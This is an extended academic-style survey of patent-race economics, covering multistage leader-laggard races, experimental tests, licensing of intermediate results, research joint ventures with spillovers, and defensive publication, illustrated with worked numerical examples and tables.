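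Simultaneous invention does not prove that anyone was racing. Two teams may get the same result because a new instrument or an earlier discovery has just made it possible, even if neither has heard of the other. In a patent race model, by contrast, firms respond to their rivals, and if the winner takes all, each firm should spend more when its rival does.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, looked for this response in drug discovery, where patents protect products unusually well. They used internal data from ten major pharmaceutical firms, broken down by research programme. A promising new line of research raises spending at every firm, which could look like rivalry in less detailed data. After allowing for technological opportunity, they found only a weak correlation between one firm's investment and another's.

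This counts against the idea that drug firms match each other's spending dollar for dollar. It is weaker evidence against racing itself, because the average correlation could be close to zero if some firms speed up when a competitor does and others give up. The model also predicts a weak correlation when losers keep a substantial share. In the two-firm example, at a split of 63.5 to 36.5, a small change in one firm's speed gives the other no reason to change its own, although both are still trying to finish first.

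## Races with several stages, a leader and a laggard

A firm can be ahead only if it can finish part of the work before its rival does. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, there are two equally difficult stages, and a firm takes the lead by completing the first before its rival. Within a stage, a firm's past work does not affect its chance of completing that stage in the next moment.

The value of a firm's place in the race now depends on how far each firm has got. Each value is labeled with two digits, the first for the number of stages the firm has completed and the second for the number its rival has completed. V10 is the value of being the leader, and V01 is the value of being the laggard. V00 is the value when neither firm has completed a stage, and V11 is the value when both are working on the final stage. The speeds p10, p01, p00 and p11 are labeled the same way.

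### Solving the race backwards

The calculation starts with the final stage, because finishing the first stage has value only in leading to the final one. If both firms have reached the final stage, they are in the one-stage race described earlier. With the same prize W, discount rate r and yearly cost of 50p² million dollars, each firm chooses p = 0.696 and its position is worth 30.4 million dollars.

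One step earlier, one firm leads. The leader can win the prize, or the laggard can catch up and turn the leader's place into one worth V11:

V10 = (p10W + p01V11 − c(p10)) / (r + p10 + p01), with c'(p10) = W − V10

The laggard is working for a place in the tied race, and gets nothing if the leader finishes first:

V01 = (p01V11 − c(p01)) / (r + p10 + p01), with c'(p01) = V11 − V01

At the start, each firm will become either the leader or the laggard:

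V00 = (p00V10 + p00V01 − c(p00)) / (r + 2p00), with c'(p00) = V10 − V00

As in the memoryless race, each firm chooses the speed at which the marginal cost of speed equals the gain from its next success. The table gives the solution, with money in millions of dollars.

| Position | Value of the place | Gain from the next success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 18.0 | 35.2 | 0.352 |
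| Leader | 53.1 | 46.9 | 0.469 |
| Laggard | 5.5 | 24.9 | 0.249 |
| Both in the final stage | 30.4 | 69.6 | 0.696 |

The first result arrives after about 1.4 years on average, and the whole race takes about 3.1 years. Whoever completes the first stage first wins 83 percent of the time.

### Why the leader works harder

The leader has more to gain from its next success because that success wins the prize, while the laggard's only gets it into a close and expensive race that it may still lose. In the example, the leader has 46.9 million to gain and the laggard 24.9 million, so the leader works nearly twice as fast.

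Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader is always faster, as long as marginal costs rise with speed. The proof relies on V11 being less than half of W, which must be true because two tied firms compete for one prize and also pay for the research. Take the leader's gain minus the laggard's and multiply by r + p10 + p01. The result is

p01(W − 2V11) + r(W − V11) + (p01 − p10)V11 + c(p10) − c(p01)

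The first two terms are positive. Suppose the laggard were at least as fast as the leader. Because marginal costs rise, the other terms would add up to zero or more, so the leader would have more to gain. But the firm with more to gain works faster, which contradicts the assumption.

If the laggard catches up, both firms speed up to 0.696. The old leader's place drops from 53.1 to 30.4 million, so it has more to gain by ending the race. The old laggard is now one success away from 100 million. Each then responds to the other's extra speed by going a little faster still. (The laggard gains slightly more from drawing level than the leader loses, and this leaves room for a licence.)

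The effect of one firm first taking the lead is less certain. Being closer to the prize gives the leader a reason to speed up. Even a single firm with no rival would speed up, in the example from 0.272 in the first stage to 0.358 in the second. But the laggard may slow down, which would put less pressure on the leader and give it a reason to slow down too. The laggard also has conflicting incentives, since it has less to gain from a first-stage result but faces a faster rival.

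Grossman and Shapiro therefore solved the model on a computer for many combinations of prize, fixed cost, discount rate and how steeply costs rise with speed. If the laggard stayed in, the leader usually sped up, except in some cases where costs rose only gently. The laggard never sped up in the simulations, but Grossman and Shapiro constructed a separate case in which it would. In that case there is no discounting and only two speeds are possible, and both firms start slowly and go fast as soon as either completes the first stage. The ranges they simulated depended mostly on what the computer could handle, so the results are weak evidence of how often real firms behave this way.

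### When the laggard gives up

In the example so far, the laggard never quits, because it can always work very slowly at almost no cost. A fixed cost can make it quit. Suppose a firm has to pay 4 million dollars a year to keep its laboratory open, on top of 50p². The cheapest way to get a first-stage result is then to set p at about 0.28, which costs 8 million a year for an expected three and a half years, or 28.3 million in total. A place in the tied race is now worth only 27.2 million, so a firm that falls behind closes its laboratory. With a fixed cost of 3 million, it would carry on.

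Both firms still enter the race, and each starts at 0.450. When one completes the first stage, the other quits, and the remaining firm slows slightly to 0.439 because it no longer has a rival. The firms therefore compete only during the first stage, although the prize comes at the end of the race.

In the simulations, laggards were most likely to quit when fixed costs were large, the prize was small, the discount rate was high or costs rose steeply with speed. After a laggard quit, the leader tended to speed up if the discount rate was high or costs rose steeply with speed.

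### When a small lead settles the race

Fudenberg and colleagues had already shown that a lead of any size can be enough to make a rival drop out. In their first model, where research is profitable for one firm but not for two, a firm that starts a day after its rival leaves at once, even though it would have almost the same chance of making the discovery. It leaves because it can never become the more likely winner, since a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with experience and both firms work at the same intensity.

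Harris and Vickers found something similar in 1985, in a race without chance where firms could choose their speed. All but one firm dropped out at the start. When Harris and Vickers added chance in 1987, the laggard could stay in, but it spent less than the leader, as in Grossman and Shapiro's race.

Fudenberg and colleagues call overtaking in expected progress "leapfrogging", and they describe two ways it can happen. One is through luck, when a firm with less experience completes the first stage before its rival, which may then quit. Such luck can become less valuable over time, because a rival with enough experience will stay in the race after losing the first stage.

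Leapfrogging can also happen because firms see each other's progress late. In the third model, a firm takes zero, one or two steps towards the finish in each period, without knowing its rival's choice for that period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace of one step per period. Tied firms near the finish both take two steps.

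When the leader is one step ahead, both firms have to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is 100 million, one step costs 5 million and two steps cost 12 million. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the laggard knew the leader would take one step, it would take two and force a tie. If it knew the leader would take two, it would quit, and the leader would have wasted 7 million. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 76 percent of the time, and the laggard quits 86 percent of the time. The laggard has less than a 2 percent chance of getting the patent, and on average it does no better than by quitting.

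As the delay in seeing a rival's progress gets shorter, this remaining competition disappears, and even the smallest lead makes the laggard leave. In these models, making progress more visible can therefore end a race early. It is unclear how far this applies to real research, where a firm may not know how much work is left. A larger prize doesn't bring back a laggard that is two steps behind, but it makes nearly even firms compete for longer, and in this model most of that extra effort is duplication.

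In all these models, the laggard can only spend more, spend less or leave. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds a choice between steady progress and a gamble that may put a contestant further ahead or set it back. The laggard drops out once the lead is large, but it gambles before then, however poor the average return. If the gamble's average return is middling, the leader also gambles when the laggard is close to quitting, hoping to drive it out. A laggard that has cut its spending may therefore be doing riskier work.

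### When the laggard works harder

Other economists doubted that real laggards give up so easily. Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome in 1998, years after the publicly funded Human Genome Project began. Doraszelski (2003) describes Celera as the underdog and credits it with completing a draft first, in 2000. His paper, *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, presents a model in which the laggard can outspend the leader.

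In his model, there are no stages. A firm's hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge from past effort. The constants λ and γ set how much each contributes. If ψ is 1, every unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate. If ψ is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before. Knowledge can also fade, for instance when experienced staff leave. With γ at zero, the model turns back into Reinganum's memoryless race.

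A firm's effort in this race might bring the discovery now, and it also adds to the stock of knowledge that might bring the discovery later. A firm with a large stock has a good chance of winning even if it does little today, so it can spend less. Doraszelski calls this the *pure knowledge effect*. This effect is stronger for the leader, so when ψ is 1, the laggard spends more than the leader and the gap narrows.

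The laggard still usually loses. In one simulation with ψ at 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms eventually settle at, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard wins 14 percent of races that end almost immediately, and its share rises to 28 percent as longer races are included. The leader can reduce its effort because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

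Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters and set aside about 4 percent because of numerical problems. Whenever ψ was 1, the laggard outspent the leader. When ψ was 2, the laggard outspent the leader however large the gap in knowledge in only 13 percent of the combinations. More often, a laggard with little knowledge spent less than the leader at first, and worked harder only after it had built up a reasonable stock. For a given amount of combined knowledge, total spending was highest between unequal firms when ψ was 1, but between equal firms in 74 percent of the combinations when ψ was 2.

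Doraszelski's model disagrees with Grossman and Shapiro's because the two make different assumptions about what past work does for a firm. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, finishing a stage makes the next success more valuable, so progress makes effort more worthwhile. In Doraszelski's race, knowledge from past work can produce the discovery without further effort, so it partly replaces effort. A leader with enough knowledge could stop work and still expect to win. Doraszelski acknowledges that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, his model would come closer to one in which the leader pulls away. His assumption suits experiments that are already running and need only time, but it is less convincing for projects in which every result needs more work before it is useful.

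He also cites evidence that laggards try to catch up. Khanna found this in 1995 among makers of high-end computers, and Lerner found in 1997 that disk drive makers behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. This counts against the idea that a small lead usually decides the race. But these firms sold one generation of products after another, so a firm that lost one round could still hope to win the next.

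### Races without a finish

In some models the race never ends. Two firms keep innovating, and what each earns depends on the gap between them. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the gap in such a race tends to grow or shrink. One important influence in their model is the firms' combined profit, which tends to push the gap towards sizes at which the two earn more together. If a leader and a laggard together earn more than two equal firms do, this favours a lasting leader.

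Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that firms do not always try hardest when they are level. A firm may invest when it is well ahead, to put its rival out of reach for a long time, or when it is behind, to regain the lead. In a race with a finish, a comfortable leader only has to fund the remaining work, but in an endless race it also has reason to invest to discourage future challenges.

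Accumulated knowledge can also reverse how a leader responds to a growing lead. In *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), when firms do not learn from their research, the leader works harder as its lead grows, to avoid competition later. If firms gain experience by doing research and can lose it, the leader works less as its lead grows, and the laggard can catch up.

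### What people do in laboratory races

The models disagree, but experiments can show how people behave when the rules are fixed and they are paid according to their results. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multistage race with chance. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, as predicted, but players tended to invest more as they progressed whether or not they were tied, so the tie may have had little to do with it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

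Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race with steps. They had 94 people play ten races each, always against a new anonymous opponent, for 470 races in all. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, worth 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players invested in the same round, each received an extra point, which represented a spillover of knowledge between them. Some races began level, while in others one player started two or four points ahead.

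In races that began far from the finish, tied players bought an average of 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. In the shorter races, the figures were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. This order matches the theory, and players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. The theory also predicts that a follower will quit at a gap of two or more, while the leader buys one point a round, but followers did not quit when predicted.

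| Gap in points | Followers who bought nothing | Followers who bought two points | Leaders who bought two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

At gaps of five or more, followers bought nothing in about 94 percent of cases. People gave up gradually, and later than the theory predicts, which made the races more expensive than necessary. In the long races that began with a gap of two, pairs lost about 20 percent of the most they could have earned together, when the predicted loss was zero. In those that began level, they lost 27 percent, less than the predicted 38 percent.

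Followers may have stayed partly because buying two points cost only 20 Canadian cents, and people who come to a laboratory to play a game may prefer playing to watching. A company losing millions has a stronger reason to leave. Players also came closer to the predictions in the second half of each session, so some of the extra competition was probably due to inexperience.

Kassab and Xie also report that players invested about 0.8 points more, after allowing for the gap, when both had received the extra point in the previous round. They take this to mean that spillovers encourage investment. But players received the extra point only if both had just invested, and people who invest in one round may keep investing in the next out of habit. The comparison can't separate the effect of the spillover from that habit.

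Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, ran endless races with several prizes. In theory, small changes in the parameters should decide whether competition lasts or one player becomes an entrenched leader. The players were much less sensitive to such changes, and in most versions one player ended up with a lasting lead. Breitmoser and colleagues report in the working paper that investment was highest when rivals were close, as models of staged races predict for firms near the finish. These results make it hard to trust very precise predictions about when a laggard will quit. They better support the broader claim that close races are intense and that a large lead discourages the player behind.

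In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarise, players could choose their investment together or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. A possible reason is that holding back becomes harder as the prize gets closer. In the two-stage example, tied firms have about twice as much to gain from their next success in the final stage as in the first.

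## Licensing partial results and researching jointly

In the two-stage race, the laggard spends money to reproduce a result that the leader already has. The leader could end this duplication by licensing the result to the laggard for a fee. But it would then lose its lead, so both firms can gain only if the license raises their combined expected profits.

### When a licence suits both firms

After a licence, both firms work on the final stage and each place is worth V11. Without one, the leader's place is worth V10 and the laggard's is worth V01. Grossman and Shapiro conclude that a licence can pay if

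2V11 > V10 + V01

The fee only moves money from one firm to the other, so it doesn't appear in the condition. In the example, the left side is 60.8 million dollars and the right side is 58.6 million. The leader loses 22.7 million by giving up its lead, and the laggard gains 24.9 million by catching up, so any fee between those two amounts leaves both better off.

A licence gets the firms the prize sooner, which is worth about 7.5 million to them, but it also starts the most expensive part of the race. Both firms speed up to 0.696, which adds about 5.3 million to their expected spending. Their combined gain is therefore only 2.2 million.

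With a larger prize, the firms race harder after licensing, and the gain from the licence can disappear. A licence is worth 2.6 million to the pair if the prize is 50 million, but it would lose them 0.2 million if the prize is 200 million. The example fits Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, in which licences were most likely to pay when the prize was small, the discount rate was high or costs rose steeply with speed. In their conclusion, which covers licences together with two other arrangements, they suggest that cooperation is most likely to pay when the prize is large. For licences, that seems to conflict with their simulations.

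If the laggard has instead already left for good, the leader's position is worth 64.2 million. That is more than the 60.8 million that two tied firms would be worth together, so no licensing fee could make it profitable for the leader to bring the rival back.

However, Grossman and Shapiro found that a licence can pay even if the laggard would otherwise quit, provided that the discount rate is high or costs rise steeply, because a second laboratory with its own staff and ideas is then especially valuable. In the example, at a discount rate of 20 percent, the leader would be worth 53.7 million alone, while two tied firms would be worth 56.2 million together. The licence starts to pay at a rate of about 15 percent.

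This shows only that a profitable deal exists. Grossman and Shapiro leave out the difficulty of reaching one, which may be considerable. A laggard can't easily judge a research result before seeing it, and has little reason to pay for it afterwards.

### What the firms do if they expect a licence

The prospect of a licence also changes how firms behave before either has a result to license. If the leader can charge the full 24.9 million, winning the first stage becomes more valuable, and both firms start faster. If the laggard can hold the fee down to 22.7 million, falling behind matters less, and both start more slowly. Grossman and Shapiro point out that a firm may therefore want to commit in advance not to license, even though it would gain from a licence later, but that it may find it hard to do so.

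They also consider two other arrangements. Under an *intermediate patent*, the first firm to finish the first stage gets a patent on the result, and the other must leave the race. In a *research joint venture*, the firms coordinate their first-stage research and both receive the result, then compete in the final stage. The table shows each arrangement applied to the example, with money in millions of dollars.

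| Arrangement | Speed per firm in the first stage | Expected time to discovery | Value of the race to both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.352 | 3.1 years | 35.9 |
| Licence at a fee of 24.9 | 0.367 | 2.1 years | 37.4 |
| Licence at a fee of 22.7 | 0.340 | 2.2 years | 38.2 |
| Intermediate patent | 0.455 | 3.9 years | 37.3 |
| Joint venture in the first stage | 0.202 | 3.2 years | 40.7 |

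A licence brings the discovery forward by almost a year. An intermediate patent delays it, because only one laboratory works on the final stage. The patent still helps the firms a little in this example, since it removes the expensive competition at the end. But in some of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, an intermediate patent made the first stage so competitive that the firms lost more there than they saved later.

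The joint venture is the most profitable arrangement for the firms. Like a licence, it prevents duplication, and it also lets them hold down their first-stage spending. Grossman and Shapiro conclude that whenever two firms would agree to a licence, they would do better with a joint venture. However, the joint venture may be worse for everyone else. If the discovery is worth more than about 145 million to society, society does better with the licence at 24.9 million, because the earlier discovery justifies the extra spending.

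A joint venture can also reduce the firms' profits, because it guarantees that both reach the final stage together. Suppose each laboratory has a fixed cost of 5 million a year. In an ordinary race, the firm that fell behind would quit after the first stage. At the start, that race would be worth 18.6 million to the two firms combined, compared with 18.4 million under a joint venture. Grossman and Shapiro found such losses when fixed costs were large or prizes were small.

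### Whether sharing gets harder near the finish

A two-stage project has only one intermediate result to sell. In *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, Erkal and Minehart (2008) ask how firms' willingness to share changes over a longer project, with N equally difficult steps. A firm pays c a year to do research and completes its current step at hazard rate α. It can't change its speed, but it can quit for good. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to sell the laggard one step. The leader sets the fee so that the laggard is no better off than if it had refused. Courts can see how far each firm has got, and they enforce the licences.

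The first firm to finish earns a monopoly profit of πM a year. If the other finishes too, each earns πD a year from then on. πD is low when the two products compete intensely.

Take a project with two steps, and suppose that the leader has finished and the laggard needs one more step. Without a licence, the two firms together earn πM − c a year until the laggard finishes. With one, they earn 2πD immediately. They therefore share if

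2πD > πM − c

Now go back to when the leader had completed one step and the laggard none. If the firms are going to share the second step anyway, nobody will ever have a monopoly to protect, so sharing the first step costs them nothing. If they aren't going to share the second step, they share the first if

k(πM + c) + (1 − k)(2πD − πM + c) > 0, where k = ((α + r) / (2α + r))²

The weight k reflects the possibility that the laggard will finish first, in which case sharing makes the monopoly profits arrive sooner. Once the leader has finished, the laggard can no longer finish first, so only the second bracket remains, which is the condition for sharing the last step. The condition for sharing earlier is easier to meet, so as long as the laggard never quits, the firms may share early and stop later, but they never do the reverse.

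Erkal and Minehart illustrate the model with a hazard rate of 0.5, a discount rate of 20 percent and a research cost of 0.5. If amounts are in millions a year and each firm earns 1 million when both sell, the firms share both steps when a monopoly earns less than 2.5 million. Between 2.5 and about 5.7 million they share only the first step, and above that they share neither.

This order can reverse when product competition is intense enough to make a laggard quit. Suppose research costs stay the same, but a monopoly earns 1.2 million and each of two sellers earns 0.4 million. A laggard then gives up if it is two steps behind, but not if it is one step behind. A leader with one completed step therefore refuses to sell it, because completing the second step before the laggard completes the first would give the leader a permanent monopoly. If the laggard completes the first step in time, the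 leader can no longer make it quit, and the firms share the second step.

Erkal and Minehart proved that sharing declines for projects of two and three steps, provided that laggards never quit. For projects of up to 20 steps, they have only numerical support, which also assumes that the firms never share later on. The pattern can also fail if one firm's research costs rise from one step to the next. Stronger patents increase sharing if they only make it more expensive for the laggard to work around the leader's result, but may reduce it if they make the laggard quit.

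Erkal and Minehart find that firms always share the first step in a winner-takes-all market, where the laggard quits once the leader has finished. Grossman and Shapiro's condition does not guarantee this. The results differ because Erkal and Minehart fix the speed of research, so a licence gives the firms a second laboratory at the final step without making either work faster. In the two-stage example, both firms speed up after a licence, and with a prize of 200 million this costs them more than they gain. Fixed speeds may suit projects that need scarce specialists, such as the design of mainframe computers, which Erkal and Minehart mention. They are harder to justify where a firm can easily spend more on research.

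Some evidence suggests that rivals share more at early stages. Oxley and Sampson (2004), as reported by Erkal and Minehart, found that direct competitors in electronics and telecommunications equipment limited their alliances to work further from the market. *Licensing interim R&D knowledge* (Spiegel, 2008) cites a study of more than 240 American biotechnology licences. Over half came at very early stages, before any prototype or clinical results, and less than 5 percent at advanced stages.

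The biotechnology figures support the theory only weakly. Many of these agreements are between a small research firm and a large drug company, and Erkal and Minehart acknowledge that the small firm may sign early because it needs money. The two firms may also be good at different parts of the work, which would make selling an early result sensible even if neither worried about later competition.

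### Firms that are good at different stages

*Patents, imitation and licensing in an asymmetric dynamic R&D race* (Fershtman and Markovich, 2009) studies firms like these in a six-stage race. One firm is good at the first three stages and the other at the last three. The same effort costs a firm γ times as much in the stages it is weak at. Each firm can adjust its spending every quarter, and the first to finish gets a patent worth 300.

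Fershtman and Markovich assume that the firms license whenever this raises their combined value, and that they split the gain equally. The fee is therefore halfway between the leader's loss and the laggard's gain. In the two-stage example, it would be about 23.8 million dollars. They compare the race with licensing to one without licences and to one in which either firm can copy any result immediately and for free. With free copying, the race ends with two sellers, each with a profit worth 75.

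| | Combined value to the firms | Gain to customers | Quarters until the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, no licences | 47.8 | 102.1 | 12.9 |
| γ = 2, licences | 47.7 | 104.6 | 12.1 |
| γ = 2, free copying | 17.5 | 181.6 | 30.8 |
| γ = 5, no licences | 4.9 | 57.4 | 34.0 |
| γ = 5, licences | 109.1 | 90.2 | 17.2 |
| γ = 5, free copying | 17.5 | 181.6 | 30.8 |

Licences make a large difference when the firms' strengths differ widely. At γ = 5 without licences, the late specialist never enters, and the early specialist struggles through all six stages alone. With licences, the firms effectively stop racing. The early specialist completes three stages, sells the result and leaves, and the late specialist finishes the project.

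At γ = 2, the firms do license, but the option leaves them no better off over the whole race. Their combined research spending rises from 156.5 to 161.5, probably because the chance to sell a result makes firms compete harder to get it first, an effect Grossman and Shapiro noted.

Free copying is best for customers in both cases because they end up with two sellers instead of one. It works in this model because the firms' different strengths determine which firm should do each stage. If both firms have the same strengths, each waits for the other to do the work, and at these prices neither starts.

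In Fershtman and Markovich's calculations, firms with identical abilities never licensed. Fershtman and Markovich say such firms gain no technological or strategic advantage from it. But in the two-stage example, equal firms gain 2.2 million from a licence because it saves the laggard from repeating the leader's work. The size of the prize may explain the disagreement, since Fershtman and Markovich also found that firms with different strengths stop licensing once the prize is large enough. Differences in ability make licences more attractive, but the models don't show that firms license only when their abilities differ.

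### When the leader has two laggards

When a race has more than one laggard, the leader can also charge a firm for not being left out of licensing. Spiegel considers three firms part-way through a race, each with its own chance of success. A firm earns the prize only if it alone succeeds. If two or more succeed, competition eliminates their profits. A licence raises the buyer's chance of success to match the leader's.

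Suppose the prize is $100 million and the three firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent chances of success. Without licences, the leader expects to earn $28 million, which is $100 million × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8. If it licenses only the second firm, both have a 50 percent chance, and each expects $20 million before the licence fee.

The leader can raise the price of a licence by threatening to license the third firm if the second refuses. The second firm would expect only 7.5 million if it refused, so it will pay up to 12.5 million, and the leader ends up with 32.5 million. Without the threat, the second firm would pay at most 8 million, because it expected 12 million with no licences, and the leader would gain nothing from the deal.

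Spiegel finds that the leader should license both laggards if its own chance of success is below one third. Above that, it should license only the nearer one, until its chance passes a higher threshold, 60 percent in this example, beyond which it should license neither. A leader that is likely to succeed gains little from selling a licence, because the buyer will probably succeed as well and the two will compete away the prize. The leader never licenses only the weakest firm, unless the licence makes the firms tend to succeed or fail together.

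The threat can even let the leader charge for licences that transfer no knowledge. In the example, a leader that can choose how much knowledge to hand over does best by selling such licences to both laggards for a combined 6.5 million. Each laggard pays so that the leader won't give all its knowledge to the other. This works because Spiegel's leader is bound by its offers. If it could reconsider after a refusal, a leader with a better than even chance of success would prefer to keep its lead, because licensing the other laggard would lower the combined value of the leader's and that laggard's positions.

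Spiegel warns that a ban on exclusive licences may reduce the spread of knowledge, because a leader that would have licensed one rival may then license none. This prediction depends partly on how fiercely two successful firms would compete. If both could make reasonable profits, the leader would have less to fear from granting a licence.

### Joint research when results leak

The licensing models assume that a rival learns nothing unless it pays. In the standard model of joint research, from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 paper *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, some results leak to the rival. Research in this model reliably lowers a firm's production costs and both firms stay in business, so they aren't in a race. But the model helps explain why joint research speeds up some work and slows down other work.

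Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their combined output. Without research, each unit costs A to make. If the firms do amounts of research x1 and x2, the first firm's unit cost falls to

A − x1 − s·x2

where s is the share of the rival's results that leaks. The first firm's research costs g·x1²/2. The firms then choose how much to produce, and the first firm's output is

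q1 = (a − A + (2 − s)x1 + (2s − 1)x2) / (3b)

Its profit is b·q1² minus its research cost, so it benefits from anything that raises q1.

The threshold of one half comes from the term 2s − 1. A firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. Each unit of the rival's research lowers the firm's own cost by s, which counts for 2s in its favour, and lowers the rival's cost by 1, which counts for 1 against it. The rival's research therefore helps the firm if s is above one half and hurts it if s is below.

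Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect on each other. Each then does

x = (a − A)(2 − s) / (4.5bg − (2 − s)(1 + s))

If they choose their research together to maximise combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + s) / (4.5bg − (1 + s)²)

The two formulas agree when s is one half. When s is lower, cooperating firms do less research than they would separately, because they take into account the harm it does to the other firm. When s is higher, they do more, because they take into account how much it helps the other firm. The table shows research per firm when a − A is 100, b is 1 and g is 2.

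| Share that leaks | Firms decide separately | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

The rule applies only if cooperation leaves spillovers unchanged. A joint venture might also require the firms to share all their results, which would raise s to 1. If s was 0.2 before, research per firm would rise from 26.3 to 40.0, even though spillovers had been well below one half. If the firms shared all their results but kept separate budgets, research per firm would fall to 14.3, since each could rely on the other's work.

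The joint venture in the two-stage race also combines shared results with joint control. If both firms automatically received any first-stage result but set their speeds separately, each would work at only 0.113. Joint control raises this to 0.202, just as it raises research in the bottom row of the table. The venture is still slower than the ordinary race, where each firm works at 0.352, because neither firm in the venture gains a lead by finishing the first stage first.

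### Which rivals agree to cooperate

The timing of an agreement can matter as much as its terms. In an earlier version of their paper, Erkal and Minehart (2007) distinguish selling a finished result from agreeing in advance to share the next one. In their model, firms can agree in advance only while neither is ahead. In the two-stage example, a joint venture formed at the start raises the value of each firm's position from $18.0 million to $20.3 million, without payment between them. Once one firm has completed the first stage, it would lose $22.7 million by sharing without a fee.

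*The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (Silipo, 2005) analyses when joint ventures form and break up during a race. In its model, firms one step apart don't cooperate unless racing would otherwise lose money and cooperation would save a lot. If the leader is more than one step ahead, they never cooperate. Firms that do cooperate move towards the discovery slowly.

Silipo's result for firms one step apart seems to conflict with the two-stage example, where a licence benefits both firms at the same gap. The licence fee most likely explains the difference, because the laggard can compensate the leader for its lost advantage by paying 23.8 million, whereas a joint venture that treats both firms equally cannot compensate the leader.

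Silipo tested these predictions in the experiment mentioned earlier, which covered 86 races. The results supported the theory, but the pattern was less clear than predicted. Because 86 races is a small sample for comparing behaviour at several gaps, the experiment is stronger evidence that a lead discourages cooperation than that cooperation stops completely at a gap of two.

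## Publishing, patenting or hiding a partial result

A firm can share a result with a chosen partner on agreed terms, through a licence or joint venture, or it can publish the result and give it to every rival for free. A firm that is losing a patent race can have a good reason to publish, even though doing so looks like a mistake.

### How a laggard's publication lengthens the race

To be patented, an invention must be new and must not be an obvious step from the *prior art*, which is roughly everything already public. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, imagines a firm with a computer chip 10 percent faster than the best one available. If a rival publishes a design that is 5 percent faster than the best available chip, which is too small an advance to patent, the first firm's chip may no longer be a big enough advance to patent either.

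Lawyers and economists call this *defensive publication*. A laggard can do it because publishing requires less than patenting. Parchomovsky explains that a firm seeking a patent needs a working invention, whereas theoretical results may be enough to change the prior art.

Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, modelled a race in which publishing a partial result sets both firms back. This helps the laggard by giving it more time to catch up.

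Suppose a patent requires three steps beyond the prior art. The leader has completed two steps and the laggard one, and each is equally likely to complete the next. The laggard wins only if it completes two steps before the leader completes one, which happens 25 percent of the time. If the laggard publishes its one step, that step becomes prior art and the patent requires a fourth. The leader learns nothing, because it had already taken that step, but it then needs two more steps and the laggard needs three. The laggard's chance of winning rises to 31 percent.

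The race also becomes more expensive, because the average number of remaining steps rises from 1.5 to 3.1. If the patent is worth 100 million dollars and the firms don't discount the future, the laggard gains by publishing if each firm spends less than about 3.8 million dollars between one step and the next. If research is free but the firms discount the future, the laggard gains only if waiting for one more step reduces the value of the prize by less than about 13 percent. This fits Bar's finding that firms publish more when they are patient or have a high chance of success. She also finds that they publish when the rival is close to winning. If the leader in the example had been two steps from a patent instead of one, publishing would have raised the laggard's chance of winning by 3 percentage points instead of 6.

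The leader would rather pay the laggard to keep quiet. If each firm spends 2 million between steps, publication costs the leader 9.5 million and earns the laggard 3 million, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Parchomovsky argues that a laggard can use the threat of publication to get a licensing agreement before the patent exists, and so get a share of a prize that is supposed to go entirely to the winner. He notes that competition law may restrict such deals. The firms must also know about each other, and a leader with several laggards would have to pay all of them.

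The expected winner can also publish first, to protect itself against a rival's publication. Parchomovsky calls this "double preemption". It can work in the United States because inventors there have a year to file for a patent after publishing their own results.

### Whether firms really publish to block rivals

Henkel and Pangerl (2008) found that 70 percent of the companies in their sample published defensively, for up to a third of their inventions. Their 56 interviews covered most of the industrial firms in Germany's DAX 30 stock index. But a company may publish defensively even if nobody else is trying to make the invention, just so it can keep using it without paying for a patent.

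A change in American law in March 2013 provides a better test. Before then, a firm could win a patent by using its laboratory notes to prove it had invented first. Since then, the first inventor to file wins, so a rival's publication can block a patent at any time until the firm files. Parchomovsky had predicted that such a change would favour firms that want to publish over firms that want to patent.

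Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, compared American companies' publications before and after the law passed, using data from 2008 to 2015. They counted a company as a laggard in a technology if the share of its patents in that technology was in the bottom quarter among its peers. IBM was a laggard in aircraft, which accounted for 0.004 percent of its patents, while Boeing, at 9.4 percent, was not. After the change, companies filed fewer patents in the fields where they lagged and published more scientific papers related to those fields. The patent office also rejected more of their competitors' applications as obvious or not new, relative to the competitors of companies that did not lag.

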